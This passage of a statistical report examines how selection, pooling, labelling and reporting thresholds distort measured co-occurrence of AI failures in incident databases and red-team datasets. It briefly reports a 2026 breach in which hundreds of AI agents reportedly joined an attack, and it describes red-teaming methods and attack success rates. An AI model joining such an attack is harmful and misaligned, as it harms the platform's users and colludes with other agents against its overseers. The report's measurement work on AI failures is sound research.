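|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory disease; disease of the bones and organs of movement | 1.06 | 4.06 | 29% | 7% | 10% | 9% |
| Allergic or metabolic disease; fatigue | 1.89 | 0.37 | 8% | 15% | 21% | 8% |

Among people who had been in hospital, two nearly unrelated conditions had a strong positive association, while a positive association between two others became negative. The exact values are sensitive to small changes because only five people in the hospital subset had both conditions in the first row, and only one in the second. One more person with both in the second row would have raised the hospital odds ratio from 0.37 to 0.73. The comparisons are better evidence that the bias can go in either direction than of how large it usually is.

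### A database with no clean interactions

In the earlier example of a chatbot with 100,000 interactions, leaks and false statements are independent. An interaction might have a 1% chance of entering an incident database if it has one of these failures, a 10% chance if it has both, and no chance if it has neither.

| Failures present | Interactions | Inclusion probability | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|
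| Leak and false statement | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Leak only | 980 | 1% | 9.8 |
| False statement only | 1,980 | 1% | 19.8 |
| Neither | 97,020 | 0% | 0 |

The share of double failures, or Jaccard index, is 0.67% among all interactions with at least one failure, but 6.3% in the records. An analyst who used the 6.3% as an estimate for all failures would overstate the overlap by a factor of more than nine.

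Lift gives the opposite impression. The database has 31.6 expected records, of which 11.8 contain a leak and 21.8 a false statement. If leaks and false statements were independent within the database, about 8.1 records would contain both, but only 2 do. Lift is therefore about 0.25 and the odds ratio is 0, both indicating a negative association. Depending on the measure, the same database can make failures that are unrelated in use seem to coincide unusually often or unusually rarely.

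The negative association comes from the empty "neither" cell. Every record has at least one of the two failures, so a record without a leak must contain a false statement. Nguyen and colleagues use a similar example in which guests at a party develop a fever if they have flu or eat tainted food. The two are unrelated among all the guests, but if nothing else causes fever, every feverish guest who avoided the food must have flu.

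If the "neither" cell is empty, lift can't exceed 1, however overrepresented double failures are. With *a* records of both failures, *b* of only a leak and *c* of only a false statement, lift is *a*(*a*+*b*+*c*) divided by (*a*+*b*)(*a*+*c*). The denominator is larger than the numerator by *bc*, so lift is below 1 whenever each failure sometimes appears alone. In the earlier variation with 200 double failures, leaks and false statements coincide ten times as often as chance predicts. With the same inclusion probabilities, the database would have 20 records with both, 8 with only a leak and 18 with only a false statement. Lift would be 0.86, so a strong positive association would look like a weak negative one.

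Autopsy records can mislead in a similar way because they include only people who died. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a medical paper that used such records to claim a negative correlation between cancer and arteriosclerosis, the hardening of the arteries. A simple numerical example showed that differences in the risk of death could produce this correlation even if the diseases were unrelated among the living.

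### What fills the "neither" cell

Most incident databases cover more than two failures, so some records contain neither a leak nor a false statement. Suppose the chatbot also produces abusive replies, independently of the other two failures. An interaction with both a leak and a false statement still has a 10% chance of entering the database, and any other interaction with at least one of the three failures has a 1% chance. The expected records for leaks and false statements remain 2, 9.8 and 19.8, but the "neither" cell now contains records too.

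| Share of interactions with abuse | Expected records with neither a leak nor a false statement | Lift in the records | Odds ratio in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5% | 48.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 97.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 194.0 | 1.75 | 2 |

Leaks and false statements are independent in use in every row. Whether they appear negatively or positively associated depends on how common abusive replies are, even though abuse is unrelated to either. An editor who stopped accepting reports of abuse would therefore change the apparent association between leaks and false statements.

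The result also depends on which combinations of failures are more likely to enter the database. Suppose instead that any interaction with two or more of the three failures has a 10% chance of entering. Leaks or false statements accompanied by abuse then enter more often, which adds records to the cells for leaks without false statements and false statements without leaks. With abuse in 20% of interactions, the odds ratio between leaks and false statements is 0.26 instead of 2, and no rate of abuse would raise it above 0.28.

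Hospital studies face the same difficulty in choosing a comparison group. Krumkamp and colleagues analysed data from two Ghanaian hospitals in *Association Between Malaria and Invasive Nontyphoidal Salmonella Infection in a Hospital Study* (2016). According to Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias*, comparing children who had salmonella with uninfected children gave an odds ratio of 0.4, as if malaria protected against salmonella. Comparing them with children who had other bacterial infections gave 1.9, as if malaria raised the risk. Other evidence increasingly supports a positive association, which makes the second comparison more credible, but the hospital data alone could support either conclusion.

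A poor comparison group can also hide a real association. Kraus imagines a population in which lung cancer affects 133 in 100,000 smokers and 50 in 100,000 non-smokers, for an odds ratio of about 2.7. Half of the people with lung cancer are in hospital. An investigator compares them with patients who have other diseases, wrongly assuming that those diseases are unrelated to smoking. The other diseases put 1.4% of smokers and 0.5% of non-smokers in hospital. Smokers therefore make up about 80% of both patient groups, so the association disappears. Using other AI failures as the comparison group carries the same risk. For example, if leaks often accompany abuse, a database with many abuse reports could hide a real association between leaks and false statements.

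### Is the odds ratio safe?

Using the odds ratio might avoid these problems because, unlike lift and the Jaccard index, it doesn't depend on how common the two failures are. A researcher can collect many examples of a rare failure and a modest comparison group and still estimate the odds ratio correctly.

Selection doesn't change the association if it depends on only one of the failures. In another of Kraus's examples, 60% of people smoke, whether or not they have lung cancer. Half of those with lung cancer are in hospital, but only 0.5% of everyone else is there with a suitable comparison disease. Despite this hundredfold difference, 60% of both hospital groups smoke, as in the population, because smoking doesn't affect admission. In the formula, s₁₁ equals s₁₀ and s₀₁ equals s₀₀, so the selection terms cancel.

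The odds ratio also has an advantage here. Suppose that, in the variation with 200 double failures, an auditor samples 10% of the interactions with a leak and 0.1% of those without one. The expected numbers are 20 interactions with both failures, 80 with only a leak, 1.8 with only a false statement and 97.2 with neither. The odds ratio is still 13.5, but lift has fallen from 10 to 1.8. Nguyen and colleagues make the more general point that when two variables are truly associated, the absence of interaction on the ratio scale prevents selection from biasing the odds ratio, but not the other measures.

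The protection no longer applies when selection depends on the combination of failures in a way the product rule doesn't describe. Kraus thought researchers had become too suspicious of hospital data, but his defence applies to characteristics such as smoking or occupation, which don't bring anyone to hospital by themselves. He agreed with Berkson that comparing two active diseases carries a considerable risk of finding a false association. AI failures are more like diseases than like smoking in this respect, since either failure can be the reason someone files a report.

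Even a modest selection bias factor can reverse a weak association. *Why most studies into COVID19 risk factors may be producing flawed conclusions* (Fenton, 2020) gives an example in which smoking has no effect on the risk of COVID-19. Among people with the disease, 10% of smokers and 25% of non-smokers get a test. Among people without it, 5% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get one. About 18% of the tested smokers have the disease, compared with 22% of the tested non-smokers, so smoking appears to protect against it. Fenton then raises the true rate among smokers from 10% to 11%, and the tested smokers still have the lower rate. The selection bias factor in this example is 0.8, which is enough to make any true odds ratio between 1 and 1.25 appear to be below 1.

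An analyst who knew the four inclusion probabilities could correct the distortion by weighting the records, provided that none of the probabilities is zero. Weighting can't restore clean interactions if they can't enter the data.

### Pooling different models

A false association can also appear in a complete record of every interaction. Fenton distinguishes colliders from confounders, which influence both variables being compared. The model that produced a reply is a confounder, since a weak model may be prone to several unrelated failures. Suppose one model leaks data in 10% of its replies and makes false statements in 20%, while another leaks data in 1% and makes false statements in 2%. Each model produces 10,000 replies, and the two failures are independent within each model. They still appear associated when the replies are pooled, because the first model produces most of both.

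| | Both failures | Leak only | False statement only | Neither | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 200 | 800 | 1,800 | 7,200 | 1 |
| Stronger model | 2 | 98 | 198 | 9,702 | 1 |
| Pooled | 202 | 898 | 1,998 | 16,902 | 1.9 |

The pooled odds ratio is 1.9 because a reply containing a leak is more likely to have come from the weaker model, which also makes more false statements. If one model leaked more and the other made more false statements, pooling would make the association negative. For example, if one model leaks in 10% of its replies and makes false statements in 2%, while the other leaks in 1% and makes false statements in 20%, the pooled odds ratio is 0.29.

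The pooled odds ratio also depends on the mix of models. It would be 3.4 if the weaker model in the table produced 10% of the replies instead of half, and 1.1 if it produced 90%. A dataset's compilers can therefore change the association by testing one model more than another, even if they sample each model's replies at random.

Mixing prompts or periods can have the same effect. Questions about living people may lead to both leaks and false statements, and an update to a chatbot may reduce both. *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* warns against this "mingling of records" with a medical example. A hospital has 100 male patients, of whom 30% die, and 100 female patients, of whom 60% die. Doctors give a new treatment to 80% of the men and 40% of the women. If the treatment has no effect, 40% of the treated patients and 52.5% of the untreated patients will die. The rates differ only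 because men make up a larger share of the treated group.

Pooling can also reverse an association that exists within every group, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* gives the example of two researchers submitting papers over two years. Journals accepted 60% of Mr A's papers and 40% of Ms B's, yet Ms B had the higher acceptance rate in both years. Two AI failures could similarly be negatively associated within every model but positively associated in the pooled data.

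A false association from pooling is easier to correct than one from selection, if the records identify the relevant groups. In *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease*, Mantel and Haenszel (1959) recommend controlling for the factors that could produce a misleading association, or matching cases on them. For AI failures, this means comparing replies from the same model to similar prompts in the same period. A selection bias factor within each model would remain.

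Some variables are unsuitable for this kind of adjustment. If leaks and false statements both make an incident more severe, then severity is a collider, and comparing only incidents of equal severity can create an association between the two failures. Nguyen and colleagues show that adjusting for a collider in a linear regression can also introduce bias. Model, prompt type and date are safer to adjust for because they are fixed before either failure occurs.

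### Errors that affect both labels

Labelling mistakes put cases in the wrong cell of the table, so they can create an association even in a random sample from a single model, where there is no selection or pooling.

This can happen when finding one failure makes an annotator look harder for the other. Sackett describes a medical equivalent. In a study of 36 children with thyroid cancer, routine questioning and records identified earlier radiation exposure in 28% of cases, and an intensive search raised this to 47%. In another study, of 22 children, the figure rose from zero to 50%. Doctors who search harder when they already suspect a link will tend to find more evidence for it.

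Suppose annotators of the 100,000 chatbot interactions find every leak but normally notice only half of the false statements. After finding a leak, they read the rest of the reply closely and catch every false statement. They will record 20 double failures, 980 leaks alone, 990 false statements alone and 98,010 clean interactions. The odds ratio is about 2, and all the apparent association comes from reading replies with leaks more closely.

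False alarms can distort an observed association more when failures are rare. Suppose an automated judge labels 100,000 interactions and catches every failure correctly, except that in one interaction in a thousand, a formatting problem makes it assign both failure labels regardless of the content. The judge is 99.9% reliable, but it will count about 120 double failures instead of 20, and the odds ratio will be about 6. *The Granularity Gap* took both of its scores from one judge, so it is open to errors of this general kind.

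Sackett considers measurement errors easier to prevent than sampling biases, and recommends keeping interviewers unaware of a patient's diagnosis. The equivalent for AI failures is to have separate annotators label each failure without seeing each other's labels. Berkson, whom Sackett quotes, saw no comparably simple remedy for selection, because he thought that correcting a hospital association would require data that could answer the original question on their own.

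## How incidents reach a database and what this does to pairs of failures

Before an AI incident can enter a database, someone has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system and make it known. Mengesha and colleagues describe this path as six filters. A second failure can make an incident more or less likely to pass each one. Even if the incident passes them all, editors or software can lose a real pair of failures or create a false one when they group and label the reports.

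### Six filters between a failure and a record

The filters are detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. An incident must pass all six, so its inclusion probability is the product of its chances of passing each filter, given that it passed the earlier ones. The selection bias factor is also a product, with one term per filter. If each filter contributed a factor of only 1.2, the six together would multiply the odds ratio by about 3. Filters that bias the odds ratio in opposite directions can partly cancel each other.

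Mengesha and colleagues designed the filters for incidents in general and give no pass rates for single failures or pairs, so the claims below about pairs are inferences from how each filter works. As the product rule showed, the odds ratio can be too low even when double failures pass the filters more often than single ones.

Incidents with two failures should be detected more often than incidents with one, because noticing either failure is enough to notice the incident. But people may notice only one of the two. Suppose they notice 50% of leaks and 20% of false statements, independently of each other. They will notice something wrong in 60% of the incidents that contain both, but they will notice both failures in only 10%. Five out of six detected double failures would then look like single ones.

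An incident reaches a database only if someone recognises the harm as an AI failure. One obvious AI error can help, since a person who gets an absurd reply from a chatbot may start to wonder what else it got wrong. Double failures should therefore usually be easier to recognise than single ones. The exception is when either failure would have caused the harm alone. Blaming an AI system involves claiming that the harm would not have happened without the system's behaviour (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*), and in this case that claim is false for each failure taken separately.

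**Recording.** A record of the harm has to exist and survive. A chat transcript preserves everything in a reply, so a reply with two failures should be recorded about as often as a reply with one. A pair is more likely to be lost when its failures leave traces in different places, such as a transcript and a log of database access, because both records have to survive. Paeth and colleagues warn that operators may log too little, and that logs can be corrupted or deliberately destroyed.

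**Disclosure.** Two failures in the same incident may give a victim more reason to complain and a company more reason to keep quiet. The first effect probably matters more, because companies seldom volunteer incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found only 33 of the incidents (1.7%) reported there, although the companies may have disclosed others elsewhere. Incidents with two failures are therefore probably more likely to become public, but reports may omit one of the failures. For example, a journalist who writes about a leak may leave out the false statement that came with it.

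**Capture.** The database has to pick up the report. Double failures have more chances of being picked up if they attract more coverage, but no data show whether they attract more coverage.

An incident must also fall within the database's scope. An incident with two failures can qualify through either one, so it should meet the definition at least as often as an incident with only one of them. This alone can create a strong association between the failures in the database. For example, a database of harms excludes a false statement that harms nobody, but it can include one that occurs alongside a harmful leak. If annotators label both failures, harmless false statements will appear in the database only when there is also a leak, even if the two are unrelated in use.

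### Volunteers and news clusters

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely mainly on news articles but collect them differently. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors submit articles about incidents that they happen to read, and some also use keyword alerts and searches.

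A small group of contributors has long shaped the database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that four named people had submitted almost half of its 657 incidents as of May 2024. The most frequent sources were American and European news outlets. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) describes an early bias towards the English-speaking world and certain companies. People at member organisations of the Partnership on AI, which then ran the database, had reported much of the original data. McGregor considered this a major reason that Google, Facebook and Amazon were among the companies with the most incidents.

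These habits can affect a pair of failures that no contributor was thinking about. A contributor who follows robot accidents will add incidents with neither leaks nor false statements. Like the abuse reports in the earlier example, these incidents add to the "neither" cell and raise the odds ratio between leaks and false statements.

The OECD monitor gets its clusters of articles from a news intelligence platform. The platform uses a rolling four-day window, so it may treat articles about the same event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart. This is a serious limitation because coverage of an incident can continue for months or years, as initial reports are followed by analysis and lawsuits.

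The monitor also collects articles about a pattern of harm instead of one event, which Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives. For their self-harm question, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed composite narratives and duplicates, three individual cases remained.

Human editing at the AI Incident Database reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Of its 12 matches for 2025, six were individual cases, three were narratives that combined several cases, and three were reports of safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies. A pair of failures in an incident database may therefore have come from a tester who was trying to produce it, or from an article that combined failures from two separate cases.

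### One case or hundreds

Merging two events into one incident can pair failures that never happened together, and splitting one event into two incidents can separate failures that did. Suppose a collection covers 250 separate events, in which leaks and false statements are independent. The first row of the table shows the data with one entry per event, and each of the other rows shows the same events entered in a different way.

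| How the events are entered | Both failures | Leak only | False statement only | Neither | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per event | 10 | 40 | 40 | 160 | 1 |
| Ten events with only a leak merged with ten with only a false statement | 20 | 30 | 30 | 160 | 3.6 |
| Five double failures split into a leak entry and a false-statement entry | 5 | 45 | 45 | 160 | 0.4 |
| Three duplicate entries for every double failure | 30 | 40 | 40 | 160 | 3 |

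A four-day window could produce either of the last two rows. If the first articles about an event describe a leak and later ones describe a false statement, the pair is lost. If all the articles mention both, the event is counted as several double failures. Duplication is especially misleading if double failures stay in the news longer than single ones.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had to choose between these errors when they grouped news reports into incidents automatically in *RiskNet*. A program predicted whether any two reports described the same event. At first they let matches form chains, so if report A matched B and B matched C, all three became one incident. In preliminary experiments, this produced a cluster of more than 260,000 reports. Any two failures mentioned in such a cluster would count as a pair.

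A stricter rule then required each new report to match every report already in a cluster. It grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. In a test on reports of 351 known incidents, it produced 476 clusters, 36% too many. The stricter rule is clearly better than the earlier one, but its remaining errors mostly split one incident into several, which tends to hide pairs of failures reported in different articles.

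Even a perfect program would have to define what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could treat the whole scandal as one incident or each family's experience as a separate one. If one family suffered from a data error and another from discrimination, treating the scandal as one incident would pair the two failures even though neither family experienced both.

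Allmendinger and colleagues count each harmful event or ongoing episode as one incident, together with any later lawsuits or investigations. This rule keeps two failures in the same incident even when the second comes to light only in court. But the longer an episode lasts, the more unrelated failures it can include. The editors of the AI Incident Database have proposed listing repeated harms as "variants" under a known incident if they involve the same systems, the same causes and similar harms. An analyst could then count either incidents or variants.

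The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how much it can matter whether a database counts incidents or agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack. A database that counts incidents would record the breach as one case, so failures by different agents would count as co-occurring. Counting agents would give about 1,200 cases, including some 500 agents that did not join the attack and could serve as a comparison group.

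Either count can be correct, depending on the question. Adding 700 separate entries to the roughly 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database would make this one event about a third of the collection. The entries also would not be independent observations, because the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

### A check against mandatory collision reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which media-based data can be compared with a more complete record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report collisions within ten days and their vehicles' mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database had 75 such incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, based on 565 media reports.

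The comparison covers January 2019 to February 2025, which the paper counts as 85 months although the dates span 74. The database had zero to four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123. Reporting delays don't seem to explain the low correlation, because shifting one series by up to six months raised it to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

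Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months in each series into phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", using the same rules for both. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. The database had no incidents in 54% of months, although companies reported at least one collision in every month of the comparison.

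Part of the mismatch may come from the database's scope and small monthly counts rather than from media attention. The database includes some incidents from outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. Its monthly counts are also so small that even a random sample of collisions would track the full record imperfectly. For example, if the state received an average of 8 reports a month with a standard deviation of 5, and the database included a random 10% of them, the expected correlation would be about 0.5. The observed correlation of 0.123 is well below that, but the assumed figures are only illustrative.

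The check is good evidence that media-based counts can miss changes in how often AI systems fail, even in an industry that journalists follow closely. It compares monthly totals rather than individual collisions, so it does not test pairs of failures. Testing pairs would require labelling the failures in both records and comparing how often the same two occur together. Without such a test, we have little reason to assume that media reports preserve the association between two failures, since they don't preserve the trend in one kind of incident.

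### Recorded harms and developers' warnings

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database with 37,401 mentions of risks that developers made in model cards on Hugging Face. Model cards are documents that describe a model's uses and limitations.

| Category | Share of incidents | Share of risks in model cards |
|---|---|---|
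| Discrimination and toxicity | 27% | 44% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 24% | 37% |
| Malicious use | 22% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 3% |

Rao and colleagues interpret the gap in malicious use as a blind spot among developers. This is plausible because developers can test a model's accuracy more easily than they can foresee how a fraudster will use it. But the gap could also reflect what journalists choose to cover. A deepfake scam with identifiable victims makes a better story than a model that performs poorly on long texts. Copying also affects the model-card figures, since about 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others and the comparison includes repeated mentions.

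Neither column measures how often failures occur in use, so neither gives reliable separate rates for calculating lift. If malicious use and discrimination were independent, the incident shares would imply that 5.9% of cases involve both, whereas the model-card shares would imply 1.8%. If a better dataset showed that 4% of cases involve both, the lift would be 0.7 using the incident shares and 2.3 using the model-card shares.

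### What a reporting threshold removes

Laws that require companies to report incidents could reduce the dependence on journalists. But a reporting duty usually applies only above some level of severity, which truncates the data by excluding incidents below the threshold. If two failures together do more harm than either alone, the threshold will also change how often they appear together in the data.

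Suppose each leak in the running example causes 3 points of harm, each false statement causes 2, and an interaction with both causes 5. The chatbot's developer must report every interaction that reaches the threshold.

| Threshold | Both failures | Leak only | False statement only | Share of reports with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 20 | 980 | 1,980 | 0.67% |
| 3 points | 20 | 980 | 0 | 2% |
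| 4 points | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At a threshold of 3, every reported false statement comes with a leak. At 4, every report contains both failures, so a regulator might conclude that they always occur together. Better compliance would not correct this, because the developer has already reported every qualifying interaction in both cases. Real incidents vary more in severity, so the pattern would be less clear-cut, but double failures would still be overrepresented if they are more likely to cross the threshold.

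Current AI reporting duties have high thresholds or narrow coverage. Under the EU AI Act, serious incidents involving high-risk systems are reported to national authorities (Article 73), and those involving general-purpose models with systemic risk are reported to the EU AI Office (Article 55). According to Mengesha and colleagues, the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious, and nobody has a mandate to combine the reports or publish them. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that amendments in force since 27 July had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

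The American laws are narrower still. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply only to a handful of companies developing the most advanced models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the reportable events are catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control, and neither law requires public disclosure. An ordinary chatbot reply that combines a leak with a false statement would rarely be reportable. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports.

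California's rule for autonomous vehicles is more useful for estimating rates because it covers minor collisions as well as serious ones and provides the miles driven. But it concerns vehicle tests, so it provides no data on failures in chatbots or other AI systems.

A threshold can also depend on who is harmed. US securities law requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents involving system failures, but for only 2% of those involving harms to society such as disinformation. These figures concern general warnings about risk, not reports of particular incidents, but if companies used the same standard to decide which incidents to report, pairs that included a harm to society would probably be missing unless the other failure threatened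 investors.

### How labels keep or lose a pair

The last step is to label the failures in each incident. Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to assign each of 9,001 incidents one of 24 types of risk. Two models agreed closely on the type, with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90. This agreement is reassuring for research on single types, but it can't show whether a second type also applied to an incident.

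Rao and colleagues likewise used a language model to place each incident or risk in one category, although they acknowledge that the categories overlap. The model chose the same category as human coders for 83% of the entries in a separate catalogue of AI risks. They differed, for example, on an entry about the risk that AI-generated content could spread false information, discriminate and leak private data. The human coders classified it as discrimination and the model as misinformation. Both labels fit, and allowing several would have kept all three pairs of risks.

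Allowing several labels per incident helps only if their number isn't tightly limited. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents by hand. They recorded every failure mode that contributed to an incident, but only the two most severe types of harm. For an incident with three harms, this rule keeps one of the three possible pairs. Milder harms are the most likely to be dropped, so the data will understate how often they accompany severe ones. The failure modes have no such limit, so they are better suited to studying co-occurrence.

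Labels can also add harms that nobody observed. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues coded the worst plausible outcome. In one incident, a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down, and the researchers assumed the decision was wrong and the user suffered significant harm. This is a reasonable way to study potential risks, but a pair that includes an assumed harm is weaker evidence than a pair with two documented harms.

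The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, one of the classification schemes used with the AI Incident Database, marks each technical cause as known or potential and keeps the supporting text and the annotator's reasons. An analyst can therefore check whether a pair of failures still appears when only known causes count. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, annotators had applied this taxonomy to 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents.

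Language models can label far more incidents, but they often miss or misapply specific labels. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to assign one or more of 25 detailed risk categories to each incident in *RiskNet*. On test incidents labelled by experts, the model they used for the full dataset had an average F1 score of 0.37 across the categories. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds, and 1 is a perfect score. Pooling all labels, which gives common categories more weight, raised the score to 0.58, so the model is probably least reliable on rare failures.

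Labelling errors distort counts of pairs more than counts of single failures. If a model finds 60% of the cases of each of two failures, and misses them independently, it will find both in only 36% of the incidents where both occur. Independent errors usually pull the odds ratio towards 1. But errors made by the same model may well be related, and they can then create an association, as in the earlier example of the judge with a formatting problem. The *RiskNet* model was also given summaries of only five articles per incident, although the largest incident had 151, so it could not label a failure that appeared only in the other articles.

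## How red-team samples are drawn and what this does to pairs of failures

Red-team data avoid two weaknesses of incident databases. Testers usually keep the full transcript, which an analyst can search for a second failure, and they can count the attempts in which nothing went wrong. But testers choose inputs to make a system misbehave, and they often see the system's replies before deciding which attempts to repeat, cut short or publish. These choices can change the association between two failures in the data even when every transcript is accurate.

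### From crowdworkers to automated search

Ganguli and colleagues built Anthropic's 2022 dataset by asking crowdworkers to make an AI assistant "behave badly". The workers were to keep to one topic per attack and, after each turn, pick the more harmful of two replies. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so quick attacks paid better than careful ones. About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. This was a sensible way to gather harmful replies for training safer models, since showing two replies gave workers two chances per turn to get one.

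Practice has since moved towards reused prompt collections and automated scoring. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-team datasets. Twenty described the work as a search through possible prompts for ones that succeed. Ten reused existing datasets, and 19 studied only single exchanges, not conversations like those of 2022. One had helped run a competition that produced more than 2 million chats, too many for people to read, so much of the judging has to be automated. Fifteen interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about testing inside AI companies. They provide more about the public datasets that outside analysts use, since academics had helped to create 73 of the 107 datasets and code repositories the researchers identified.

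### What each choice does to the table

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts on a chatbot. Leaks occur in 20% of attempts and false statements in 20%, independently. These rates are far higher than in the running example because the testers are trying to cause failures. Each row after the first in the table below applies one selection step to these attempts.

| Selection step | Both failures | Leak only | False statement only | Neither | Odds ratio |
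|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 160 | 160 | 640 | 1 |
| Each attempt aims at one assigned failure | 30 | 170 | 170 | 630 | 0.65 |
| One double-failure attempt repeated 40 times | 80 | 160 | 160 | 640 | 2 |
| Every successful attempt repeated once | 80 | 320 | 320 | 640 | 0.5 |
| Conversation stopped at the first failure | 20 | 170 | 170 | 640 | 0.44 |
| Reply with more failures kept from two | 78 | 256 | 256 | 410 | 0.49 |
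| Only attempts with a failure published | 40 | 160 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Only attempts with a leak published | 40 | 160 | 0 | 0 | Cannot be calculated |

A campaign usually assigns each attempt a target harm. In the table, half of the attempts target a leak and half target a false statement. Each failure occurs in 30% of the attempts that target it and in 10% of the others, so its overall rate is still 20%. The failures are independent within each half, but pooling the halves raises the two single-failure cells and lowers the "both" and "neither" cells. An analyst can avoid this by comparing only attempts with the same target, if the dataset includes it.

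When nobody is assigned to test for a harm, the data can contain almost no examples of it, alone or with other failures. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues drew on AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful test requests, and prioritized illegal activities over fake news about celebrities because the illegal activities seemed more serious. A dataset built this way will contain few false statements, with or without a leak. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks on their models' ability to write code, although the training data included code. They also knew from their own informal testing of successful kinds of attack that were missing from the data they released.

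Testers can also repeat what works. Some of the 2022 crowdworkers wrote one sentence template and kept swapping the words in it. If a tester finds an attempt that produces both failures and repeats it 40 times with the same result, the "both" cell doubles and so does the odds ratio. If testers instead repeat every successful attempt once, all three failure cells double while the "neither" cell stays the same, and the odds ratio falls to 0.5. Reused datasets can contain similar repetition. Another interviewee found that most of the harmful requests in the BeaverTails dataset were rewordings of the same few actions. Removing near-duplicates helps, and so does checking how many different testers produced a pair. About 50 people produced 80% of the attacks, so one person's habit could account for many of the double failures.

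Testers who stop at the first success miss some double failures. For that row of the table, each attempt is a conversation with two replies, and the tester quits as soon as one of them contains a failure. If the first reply contains a leak, the tester never sees a false statement in the second. Half of the double failures are therefore recorded as single failures, and the rest are counted only because both failures occur in the same reply. Most conversations in the 2022 data lasted one to four turns, but we can't tell from their length whether a worker stopped because the attack had succeeded.

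Keeping the reply with the most failures can lower the odds ratio even as double failures become more common. Suppose the chatbot produces two replies to each attempt, and the tester keeps the one with more failures, choosing at random if they tie. Double failures rise from 40 to 78, but single failures also become much more common and clean replies fall from 640 to 410, so the odds ratio drops from 1 to 0.49. If the tester looked only for leaks when choosing, the odds ratio would stay at 1, because selection that depends on only one of the failures doesn't change it. Workers in 2022 chose the reply they considered more harmful, and their judgments probably took several failures into account. Ganguli and colleagues used the pairs of replies to train a model that scores harmlessness. An analyst with access to those pairs could label the rejected replies too.

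Publishing only successful attempts empties the "neither" cell, as in an incident database with no clean interactions. If success means a leak specifically, every attempt without a leak disappears and no odds ratio can be calculated. The share of leaks that come with a false statement, 40 out of 200, is still correct, but it can't be compared with the share among attempts without a leak. One interviewee kept only the prompts whose replies an automated classifier had labelled harmful. Ganguli and colleagues noted that most organisations have strong incentives not to share red-team findings at all. They filtered possible personal information out of their own release, which protects people but can remove the evidence for a leak from both cells that contain one.

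### What an attack success rate estimates

The usual summary of red-team data is the attack success rate, the fraction of adversarial attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival among future patients. Defining that probability requires specifying which replies count as undesirable (the success criteria) and how often each harmful request comes up (the distribution of goals). It also requires specifying the conditions of the attack, such as the tester's resources and access to the system, and a rule for combining several tries at the same request into one result.

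Changing any of these changes what the rate estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study by Huang and colleagues in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request, and a scoring program picked the most promising reply, while the second was judged on a single reply. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time, so the two rates don't show which method is more effective.

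Red-team goals can also fail to match the success criteria. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that another study had treated as harmful. They judged that complying with only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Counting compliance with the harmless requests as a failure would put acceptable replies in the failure cells.

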